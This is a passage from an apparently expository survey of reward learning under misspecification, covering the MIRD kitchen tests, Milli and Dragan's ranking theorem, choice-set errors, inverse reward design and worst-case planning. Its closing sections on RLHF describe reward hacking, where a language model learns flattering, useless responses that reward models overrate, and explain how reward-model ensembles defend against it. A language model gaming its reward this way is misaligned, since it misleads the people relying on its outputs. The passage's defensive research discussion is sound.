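| Method | What the agent does | If each weight may be wrong independently | If agreement on behaviour is reliable |
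|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, uniform points, mixtures of recombined rewards, MIRD-IF | saves the flour | correct | too cautious |
| Mixtures of the inputs, MIRD | makes dough | gives up pasta | correct |
| Adding | makes dough, then a dish | gives up pasta | counted as correct |

The entry for adding combines two descriptions. The paper reports that the agent makes cake or toast in one test and dough in the other. Both fit an agent that makes dough on the way to a dish. Adding produces a single reward function, so the agent has no other reward to protect and no reason to stop at dough. If it goes on to bake a cake, it makes neither of the mistakes covered by the second standard, but it gives up toast, which one of the inputs strongly favours.

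Passing the second standard also doesn't prove that a method meets strong informativeness in general. Adding the inputs and taking mixtures of them both pass here, but both lose the agreement on home cooking in the restaurant meal example.

In the simplified kitchen, even a small probability on the pasta reward is enough to stop the agent from making dough. The uniform points method gives that reward a probability of 25%. Making dough then has an impact of about 12 points, while making it now instead of one step later gains only about 1.4. At a probability of 5%, which the softer version of informativeness would allow, the impact would still be about 2.4, and the agent would save the flour. It would make dough only if the probability fell below about 3% or the penalty weight were lower. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a probability of 5% would no longer stop it.

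These figures are not from the paper, and they assume there is no time limit, but they show that the distribution alone does not determine how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the main reward might be. A designer who combines reward functions and then uses this planner therefore makes an assumption about misspecification twice, in the distribution and in the penalty.

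### Two inputs that favour cake

In the second test, both input reward functions rewarded cake. One was written by hand, with a weight of 1 on cake and 0 on toast and pasta. The other came from Shah and colleagues' algorithm for learning from the state of the world. The kitchen already contained a cake, which a person had probably made, so the algorithm inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cake and almost 0 on the other features. The researchers wanted the agent to bake another cake.

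The agent baked a cake with every method except the Gaussian one, whose distribution for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This distribution gives a probability of about 22% that people dislike cake, even though both inputs favour it. A cake that people dislike would lower the reward at every later step, so the planner avoided baking one. In the simplified kitchen, the expected loss from such rewards is about 4.3 points, while baking a step earlier gains about 0.5. The agent would bake only if the penalty weight were below about 1/8.

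This failure depends on the scale of the input reward functions. Multiplying both by ten would not change the behavior that either one produces, but it would make the chance of a negative weight negligible, and the agent would bake. A designer could get the same result by assuming less noise.

The test also cannot distinguish between the six methods that succeeded. Every recombined reward favours cake, with a weight of either 0.1 or 1, so even the weak version of informativeness requires baking. A choice like the one between Alice's two flats would distinguish MIRD from MIRD-IF.

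The researchers again decided in advance what counted as correct. If the cake on the counter had been an unwanted present, and the hand-written reward had also been wrong, only the Gaussian method would have avoided a second unwanted cake.

### Inputs with unequal weights

In the third test, the researchers checked whether an input with large weights would overwhelm one with small weights. One input gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that varied from 0.01 to 0.7. The inputs' other weights were zero. The researchers also varied the penalty weight from 0.01 to 5. The correct behaviour was to make dough and then stop, and the typical failure was to make toast.

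Adding the reward functions together always failed. MIRD produced the toast failure least often, followed by MIRD-IF, and both did better than all the reward-space methods. Mixtures of the inputs did better than mixtures of the recombined rewards. The Gaussian method was about equally reliable at every cake weight, because the width of its distribution doesn't depend on the inputs.

The size of a reward matters partly because the impact formula multiplies the reward's probability by the amount the agent stands to lose under it, so a small reward gets little protection even if it is probable. In the simplified kitchen, suppose half the distribution gives cake a weight of 0.01 and the other half gives toast a weight of 1. Making toast gains about 0.49 points from acting sooner, and the expected loss of cake is only about 0.24. The agent therefore makes toast, although the two behaviours are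 equally probable. This means that balance in the sense of the fourth desideratum is not enough for this planner.

MIRD largely avoids the problem because it fits its rewards to trajectories. Cake and toast take the same steps to make, so ten cake-making trajectories give cake the same weight that ten toast-making trajectories give toast. MIRD-IF loses some of this advantage because more of the recombined rewards favour toast than cake. The same imbalance explains why mixtures of the recombined rewards did worse than mixtures of the inputs.

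With both MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent sometimes did nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace this to the negative weights that fitting can produce when every trajectory in a set makes toast. These weights can apply to dough as well as cake, and if the reward penalizes dough, the planner may leave the flour unused. The researchers consider this a middling result. Doing nothing keeps every option open, but only because flour in this kitchen never spoils and delay carries no penalty.

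### How far the results go

The tests confirm that the methods behave as their definitions imply, and they show the conflict between coverage and informativeness in an agent's actions. They do not measure the size of the tradeoff. To measure it, the researchers would have had to draw many true rewards, corrupt the inputs at a known rate, and record how much true reward each method lost through mistakes and through unnecessary caution. The first two tests each use a single pair of inputs in a single kitchen. Repeating them over five seeds shows that the outcome does not depend on a lucky sample from the distribution, but not that it would hold in other kitchens or with other kinds of error.

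The agent also never learns anything new during a test. Saving flour or stopping at dough is worthwhile if someone later says which dish they want, but the agent is scored without ever getting that answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test active learning, in which the agent chooses questions to ask. They also left out intermediate tradeoffs because these matter mainly for active learning. As a result, there is no experiment on Alice's flights, and no evidence about whether MIRD's positive weights on price and duration would cause trouble in practice.

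Every reward in the tests was linear, and the agent knew the effect of each action. The agent also acted in the same kitchen for which the learner had combined the rewards, so the tests did not measure transfer to a new environment, where MIRD's guarantees no longer apply.

The paper recommends MIRD when the agent must act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when robustness matters more. According to the paper, uniform points also work well if the only aim is to preserve options. The first test supports this claim, since uniform points saved the flour with a fraction of the computation, but in the third test they protected the smaller input less reliably than MIRD did.

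### Later work

No later study appears to have used MIRD, extended it directly or repeated the kitchen tests. Some works cite the paper only for the problem it poses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites it for ways of combining conflicting reward functions, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites an early version as an example of interest in using several sources.

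In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) object to how much computation MIRD needs and to its restriction to linear rewards in small environments. Their method, LEOPARD, trains a neural network on comparisons and ranked demonstrations together. They found that combining types of feedback often helped. However, they generated the comparisons from the true reward with the same noise model that LEOPARD assumes, and took the demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. The experiments therefore show that combining sources often helps when the learner models them fairly accurately, but they do not show what happens when a source is systematically wrong.

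The method most similar to MIRD comes from Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*. They describe the two as similar, but theirs drops MIRD's formal assumptions and uses neural networks. It learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then asks a person to compare pairs of trajectories and uses the answers to learn how much weight to give each reward function.

In one experiment, simulated experts demonstrated two jobs on a 16 by 16 grid, helping people and cleaning dirty tiles, while trying not to step on vases. The researchers then gave the learner 25 deliberately harmful answers, each preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. The method allows only non-negative weights, so if both rewards discourage breaking vases, no combination of them can encourage it. Adding the rewards preserves this agreement,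 unlike the agreement on home cooking, presumably because both learned rewards penalise broken vases directly.

The same property means that if both experts had been careless, no choice of non-negative weights could have taught the agent to avoid vases, however honestly people answered. Peschl and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases where every expert's reward leads to safe behaviour. In another experiment, they added a hand-written reward for delivering packages, which took no account of vases, and the agent tended to break more vases as the weight on deliveries increased.

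## Is it worse to assume too much information or too little?

The kitchen tests do not show which mistake is worse, because the researchers decided in advance when caution was the right answer. Researchers who study learning from people's behaviour have compared the two mistakes more directly. Milli and Dragan, who gave the example of the pavement and the grass, also proved a general result about these mistakes.

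### The ranking theorem

A *literal* human $H_0$ simply pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* human $H_1$ acts to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot $R_0$ interprets her behaviour as that of a literal human, and a pedagogic robot $R_1$ interprets it as teaching. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that a pair achieves, measured by either the total reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The theorem ranks the four possible pairs by payoff. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot comes first, followed by a pedagogic human with a literal robot, then a literal human with a literal robot, and finally a literal human with a pedagogic robot. Ties aside, a pedagogic robot does best of all when paired with a pedagogic human and worst of all when paired with a literal one.

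The proof takes one step for each pair of neighbours.

1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because a human who teaches $R_0$ improves on $H_0$ or at least matches her.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

These steps rest on three premises: the human and the robot share one payoff, each robot responds optimally to the human it assumes, and a human who teaches does no worse with a literal robot than one who doesn't teach. The teacher can be irrational in any way, and need not teach well, as long as the third premise holds.

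The robot that overestimates how informative the human is ranks last, and the robot that underestimates it ranks second. A designer who does not know which kind of person the robot will meet has a reason to build the literal robot, because its worst result, $U(H_0,R_0)$, is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worst result, $U(H_0,R_1)$.

However, the theorem ranks payoffs, not the losses that a wrong assumption causes. The literal robot comes second partly because the human is teaching. The grass example shows the difference if we invent some payoffs. The robot gets 10 points for acting on a correct conclusion about the grass and 0 for acting on a wrong one. It can also ask first, which always leads to the right answer but takes time, so it earns fewer than 10 points. A literal robot that sees the person take the pavement is only two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, so it asks,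 whereas a pedagogic robot is certain and never asks.

| Human | Robot | Payoff if asking yields 9 | Payoff if asking yields 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pedagogic | 10 | 10 |
| pedagogic | literal | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| literal | literal | 9.25 | 7.75 |
| literal | pedagogic | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Both columns follow the ranking. When the penalty for asking is small, overestimating the human loses 1.75 points compared with the correct assumption, and underestimating her loses 0.5, so the pedagogic robot is better on average only if more than 78% of people teach. When the penalty is large, overestimating loses only 0.25 points and underestimating loses 1.5, so 14% is enough. The theorem thus supports the literal robot as protection against the worst case, but which mistake loses more points depends on the penalty for asking.

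### The experiment with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. In one condition, they earned points only for their own path. In the other, they knew that a second person would watch the demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well. Participants in the second condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

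Both robots began with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions and guessed the most probable one after the demonstration. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. the literal robot with people who were trying to teach
2. the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach
3. the literal robot with people who were not
4. the pedagogic robot with people who were not

The difference between the two mismatched pairs, first and last in this list, was statistically significant and agrees with the theorem. The order of the first two pairs contradicts the theorem, although that difference was not significant. The literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one with both groups, so this evidence gives a designer no reason to build the pedagogic robot, even for people who are teaching.

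The pedagogic robot did outperform the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real participants must have deviated from that model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them had behaved literally even when asked to teach. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. When the simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

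A second simulation mixed the two models within each person's behaviour. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate when everybody had an even mixture, but 90% accurate when the mixture was fitted separately to each person, so variation between people caused most of the loss in accuracy.

This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to deviations that nobody has identified. One clue is that a mixture with only 1% of the other model fitted the demonstrations far better than either model alone. This suggests that people sometimes took steps to which a pure model gives almost no probability, and a single such step can make the robot nearly rule out the true reward.

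### Why better prediction may not help

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixture model, which predicts people better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They also prove that one model can predict behaviour from preferences more accurately than another and still be worse at inferring preferences from behaviour.

This version of their example replaces the abstract symbols with food. Suppose three people want toast and six want cake. When asked, two of the toast group praise toast and one shrugs, while four of the cake group praise cake and two shrug. Model A assumes that everyone shrugs a third of the time, exactly as observed. Model B assumes that people who want cake shrug two thirds of the time. Model A makes the nine responses four times as probable as model B does.

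The learner now has to infer what each person wants, starting from even odds. Under both models, praise makes the learner certain of the person's preference. After a shrug, the odds stay even under model A but become two to one for cake under model B. Two of the three people who shrugged did want cake, so model B is more accurate. It assigns a probability of 0.148 to all nine true preferences together, compared with 0.125 for model A.

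Model B succeeds because two errors cancel. Two thirds of these people want cake, but the learner started from even odds. If it had started from the right odds, model A would have reached 0.148 and model B only 0.128. The example therefore shows that correcting one part of a model can make the result worse while another part is still wrong, not that accurate information does harm.

### Overestimating people's reliability

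*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports a similar asymmetry for the rationality parameter $\beta$. In its simulations, a learner received five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in a gridworld and then chose the best behaviour under its average inferred reward. One version of the learner knew the person's true $\beta$, one estimated it, and one always assumed it was 1. Assuming 1 hurt performance considerably when people were much noisier than that, and hurt it less when they were more reliable than assumed.

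The paper also includes a proof that underestimation is safe when the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward remains the most likely at any assumed $\beta$. But the proof omits the denominator of the choice model, and the claim fails when the denominator is included. If Alice picks toast over cake and her true reward for toast is 1, a reward of 2 would make her choice more likely. The learner still learns which dish she prefers, but not by how much.

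Jeon and colleagues studied a less obvious source of overconfidence. A person who can give several kinds of feedback may deliberately choose the most informative kind, which makes the choice itself evidence. In simulations with 50 random reward functions, a robot that assumed people chose this way had high regret when they did not. However, regret was not always lowest when the robot's assumption matched the person's behaviour.

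### Errors about the options people had

What a choice reveals also depends on what else the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

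A calculation with Alice, which is not from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Score the healthiness of a doughnut as 0, cake as 1, a muffin as 2, toast as 3 and salad as 4. Alice either likes healthy food (a weight of 1 per point) or dislikes it (−1), with even odds at first and $\beta = 1$. She in fact likes healthy food, but the café has only doughnuts and cake, so she orders cake. What her assistant concludes depends on the menu it assumes:

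| Assumed menu | Probability that Alice likes healthy food |
|---|---|
| cake | 50% |
| doughnut, cake (correct) | 73% |
| doughnut, cake, muffin | 50% |
| doughnut, cake, toast, salad | 12% |
| cake, toast, salad | 4% |

With the last menu, Alice has apparently ordered the least healthy dish available, and the assistant concludes the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated a route through one of four 20 by 20 grids, each with lava and a goal. The person always picked the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set. For each type of error, the researchers drew six pairs of sets per grid. They measured regret against a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

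| Set the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| too small | yes | 0.04 |
| too large | yes | −0.04 |
| some routes missing, some added | yes | −0.001 |
| too large | no | 0.228 |
| some routes missing, some added | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Only this type of error can make the person's choice look like the worst one available. For that to happen, the robot must include better routes the person could not take among her options and leave out the worse ones she avoided.

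The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping her real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both directions are equally likely. This is an average over errors, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular error.

They suggest that designers should err towards a large set to make the worst type of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person with limited control of a robot arm tries to carry coffee upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of it. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement concludes that she wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot learns the wrong reward with certainty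 if it overestimates the set, but learns nothing if it underestimates it.

The disagreement is partly about which people the robot will meet. In Freedman and colleagues' results, a set that was too large did no harm on average when the person could choose the best route, but it did when she could not. The coffee example is a case where she could not. In the café example, either adding or removing options can help. If the assistant wrongly believes that toast and salad were available, adding the doughnut raises the probability of the truth from 4% to 12%, but removing everything except the cake raises it to 50%.

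The two papers also disagree about how too large a set of options affects the robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues more often found that it made the robot underconfident. The proof assumes an infinite $\beta$, so an additional option can only rule rewards out. With a finite $\beta$, it can also make the leading candidate less probable. In the café example, adding the muffin lowers the assistant's confidence from 73% back to even odds.

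Waiting for people to reveal their options is slow. Suppose someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and strongly prefers to tilt it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that at $\beta = 5$ there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

### When a more detailed model pays

Despite these results, a simple model with modest assumptions isn't always safer, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random choice, short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated belief in their own control over events. The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps and computed its probabilities exactly, so any failure was due to its model of the person.

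When the learner treated every person as noisily rational with $\beta = 10$, its inferences could be worse than the prior. Assuming $\beta = 0$ means ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior, so in these cases it was better to assume that the behaviour carried no information than to make the standard assumption. The losses from using the wrong model were much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality under the correct model.

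One of their gridworld examples shows how this happens. A short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she has not planned far enough ahead to consider a larger one farther away. The standard model assumes she considered both, so it infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more. As with the peanuts, the learner mistakes an option the person never considered for one she rejected.

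When the learner had the correct model, some degree of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality did for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality. If Alice always chose the better dish, the learner could infer only her ranking. If she chooses noisily with $\beta = 1$, she picks toast 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point more than cake and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 points more. A learner that knows $\beta$ and sees enough choices can therefore infer the strength of her preference from how often she makes mistakes.

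Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the learner did hardly better than the prior. One who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her. The learner's log loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the true reward, was 1.383 with the first driver and 0.690 with the second, which is equivalent to raising that probability from typically 25% to 50%.

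In many cases, a model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still led to better inference than a model of noisy rationality, and so did substituting one model of short-sightedness for another. But all of these people were simulated, and the candidate models included the one that had produced their behaviour. A more detailed model did no better with the real demonstrations in Milli and Dragan's study.

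### How quickly a small error grows

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* examines how closely a model must match a person's behaviour for the inferred reward to be accurate. Its negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously. For any observed actions and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance between the true and inferred parameters would be more than half the square of the largest distance between any two possible parameter settings.

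The proof gives this person a quirk that matches the data exactly. Suppose she picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know whether she values high or low numbers. It sees her pick 1 and infers that she values high ones. She actually values low numbers, but enormously overrates a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, she rarely picks a number in it, and her overall behaviour is almost the same as the model's. The learner goes wrong because its only observation falls inside the interval. Only an adversary or very bad luck would make the quirk match the data this way.

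The positive theorem excludes such quirks. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least a constant $c$, as a function of the reward parameters. Then the expected squared error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction. The bound is linear in the squared error, so the distance itself can grow faster at first. With $c = 1$, a divergence of 0.01 allows a distance of about 0.14.

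Some ordinary tasks violate the condition. In a 3 by 3 grid from the paper, moving up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The constants can also be too large to be useful. For short-sightedness, the paper bounds $D$ by a multiple of the difference between the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and an actual factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,200.

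The experiments are more encouraging than these constants. The researchers simulated players who were short-sighted or misjudged randomness in three gridworlds. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, the simulated players misjudged engine power or were not fully trained. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also trained a program to imitate 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a distant pad. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

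In each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The models of the human players also improved by moving directly towards the behaviour that generated the data, which a researcher without access to that behaviour could not replicate. Milli and Dragan's example is compatible with the theorem because the error can rise while its upper limit falls.

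### From people's behaviour to given reward functions

The ranking theorem applies to any human input, including a written reward function. A literal designer writes a function that works on the maps she has. A pedagogic designer also uses it to inform the robot, for instance by penalising lava even though none of her maps contains any. If the weight on lava is zero, a robot that assumes a pedagogic designer concludes that lava is harmless. A robot using inverse reward design assumes a literal designer and remains uncertain about lava, which is safer if she never thought of it.

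The theorem's premises hold less often when there are several input rewards. For example, when Alice praises toast to impress her friends, she is not pursuing a payoff she shares with her assistant. The theorem also cannot be used to rank MIRD and MIRD-IF, because they are not best responses to a stated model of the person. Strong informativeness resembles the pedagogic assumption in that it treats agreement as meaningful, but this is only an analogy.

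The work on choice sets applies more directly. Freedman and colleagues point out that a designer also chooses a reward function from an unstated set of options, and inverse reward design has to sum over all the functions she could have written. If her software has no setting for noise, a learner that assumes it has one may infer from her noisy but otherwise efficient robot that she does not mind noise.

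A learner often cannot correct for irrationality by modelling it in more detail, because an input reward may already contain the mistake. Suppose Alice booked cheap flights because she did not think ahead to the hours she would lose. A learner with access to her bookings could try modelling her as short-sighted, but one that receives only the resulting reward weights cannot reinterpret her choices. It can only give the weights less influence or widen the distribution around them.

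The linear bound does not apply to features that were absent when the designer wrote her reward function. In the lava example from inverse reward design, the weight on lava does not affect the likelihood, so the likelihood has no curvature in that direction and $c$ is zero. The bound then places no limit on the error, however accurate the model of the designer is.

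## How does the planning rule change the balance?

Inverse reward design leaves a robot uncertain about lava its designer never thought of. Whether the robot drives into the lava depends on how it plans with that uncertainty.

### Maximising expected reward

An agent that maximises expected reward acts as if the average of its reward distribution were the true reward, however wide the distribution is.

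Suppose a robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing a square of lava, or in 8 steps by going around. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20. The average weight is 0, so the expected total is −4 for crossing and −8 for going around. The robot therefore crosses the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava is harmless.

The width of the distribution matters if the robot can learn the weight first. It would go around only when lava is harmful and would average about 1.3 points instead of −4, so it has a reason to ask. If it cannot learn more, a wide distribution does not make a planner that maximises expected reward more cautious. The planner in the kitchen tests was cautious only because it had an added penalty for losing options.

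### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N$ from the distribution and choose the trajectory $\tau$ with the best worst-case score:

$$\max_\tau \min_i\; \theta_i^\top f(\tau)$$

In the example above, the worst case is −24 for crossing the lava and −8 for going around, so the robot goes around.

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step:

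$$\max_\tau \sum_t \min_i\; \theta_i^\top f(s_t)$$

Suppose one sampled reward gives lava a weight of −10 and ice a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. A route over one square of each scores −10 under either reward. The per-step rule scores it −20 because it can use the first reward on the lava and the second on the ice, even though neither reward penalises both terrains.

Despite this exaggeration, the per-step rule was substantially more reliable in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect this is because the number of samples is limited. For example, suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and 20 sampled rewards, each with an independent 50% chance of penalising each terrain. The per-step rule only needs every terrain to be penalised by at least one sample, which is almost certain. To recognise the worst case for a route that crosses all five terrains, the trajectory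 rule needs at least one of the 20 samples to penalise all of them, which has only a 47% chance of happening.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Subtracting the same feature values from every option shifts all the scores under a given reward function by the same amount, so the option with the highest expected reward stays the same. But the shift differs between reward functions, so the option with the best worst case can change.

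Suppose the distribution in Alice's flight example contains only her two input rewards, (−1, −9) and (−9, −1). The table gives each flight's worst-case score, measured from zero or relative to one of the flights.

| Reference | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −82 | **−47** | −56 | −82 |
| $1 flight | **0** | −5 | −38 | −64 |
| $2 flight | −35 | **0** | −33 | −59 |
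| $6 flight | −58 | −23 | **0** | −26 |
| $9 flight | −64 | −29 | −6 | **0** |

The assistant books whichever flight serves as the reference. The reference always scores 0, so the assistant can choose another flight only if it is better than the reference under every reward in the set.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for measuring rewards. If the robot uses its starting state, it tends to stay there when the sampled rewards disagree. If it uses the average features from training, it tries to reproduce familiar behaviour. The third method compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward. Training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

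### The Lavaland tests

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid-world version of the lava example. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, under four conditions:

- **A feature for each terrain.** The robot could recognise lava, but the designed reward did not penalise it.
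- **Two sensors.** The sensors agreed during training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot received 50 numbers for each square, with no lava feature among them. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **A classifier.** A program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

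With either two sensors or a feature for each terrain, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designed reward literally. It did about as well with raw observations, because rewards that implicitly penalised lava were as plausible as the designed one. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it could easily label at least one lava square as the target.

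The experiment had no robot that maximised expected reward under the inferred distribution, so it does not separate the effect of the distribution from that of the planning rule. It also counted only lava entries, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

The paper acknowledges that this kind of robot would also avoid an unforeseen pot of gold. In the detour example, going around saves 16 points if the unfamiliar square has a weight of −20, but loses 24 points if the weight is +20.

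### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models face a similar choice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. To limit how far it moves from its original behaviour, developers maximise

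$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The coefficient $\kappa$ sets the strength of this penalty and has nothing to do with the rationality parameter $\beta$.

Training can still find responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as *reward hacking*. One defence is an *ensemble* of several reward models, each of which serves as an input reward. Suppose that eight out of ten models give a response a score of 2.5 and the other two give it 0. Three common rules combine the scores as follows:

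| Rule | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 2 |
| Worst case | $\min_i r_i$ | 0 |
| Variance-penalised | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | $2 - \lambda$ |

Here $\mu$ is the average of the scores, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, which is 1 in this case, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The mean rule maximises expected reward, so it ignores the disagreement.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces these rules to a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues, in which the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. At about the same time, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but warned that an ensemble's members can fail in the same way.

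### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one problem. Let $p$ be the learner's distribution over the score of a response. An imaginary adversary replaces it with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected score as low as possible, but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}$$

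The solution takes three steps.

1. Define $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\kappa}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\kappa}/Z$. This second distribution shifts probability towards low scores.
2. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the divergence turns the expression in braces into $\kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \kappa\log Z$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at $Q = Q^*$:

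$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big]$$

3. If $p$ is Gaussian, the expectation equals $\exp(-\mu/\kappa + \sigma^2/2\kappa^2)$, and therefore

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}$$

This is the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\kappa)$. For an average of 2 and a variance of 1, the score is 1.5 when $\kappa = 1$ and 0 when $\kappa = 0.25$. The general formula in step 2 approaches the mean as $\kappa$ grows and the minimum as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

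The ten scores in the example are not Gaussian, so the two formulas give different results:

| $\kappa$ | Gaussian formula | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | −3 | 0.16 |

At $\kappa = 0.1$, the Gaussian formula gives a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that such a low score cannot be justified, but they still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, where the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

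The paper uses one coefficient both to limit how far the language model may move and to limit the adversary, which is why the formula seems to leave the designer no choice about how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues say the two limits could use different coefficients. They also show that a different starting point, treating the trained model as a Bayesian inference about good responses, leads to the score $\mu + \sigma^2/2\kappa$. Uncertainty then raises the score instead of lowering it, so caution has to come from the designer's goals. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether its default penalty works well.

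### Errors that every model shares

None of the three rules helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. Suppose ten models give a flattering but useless response a score of 5, although its true reward is 0. The mean and the minimum are both 5. The variance is zero, so the penalty is zero for any $\kappa$.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise by splitting each model's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has $J$ models, then

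$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

More models reduce only the individual part. The shared part does not appear in the second formula at all, so disagreement can be a poor guide to risk, as two hypothetical ensembles of ten models show:

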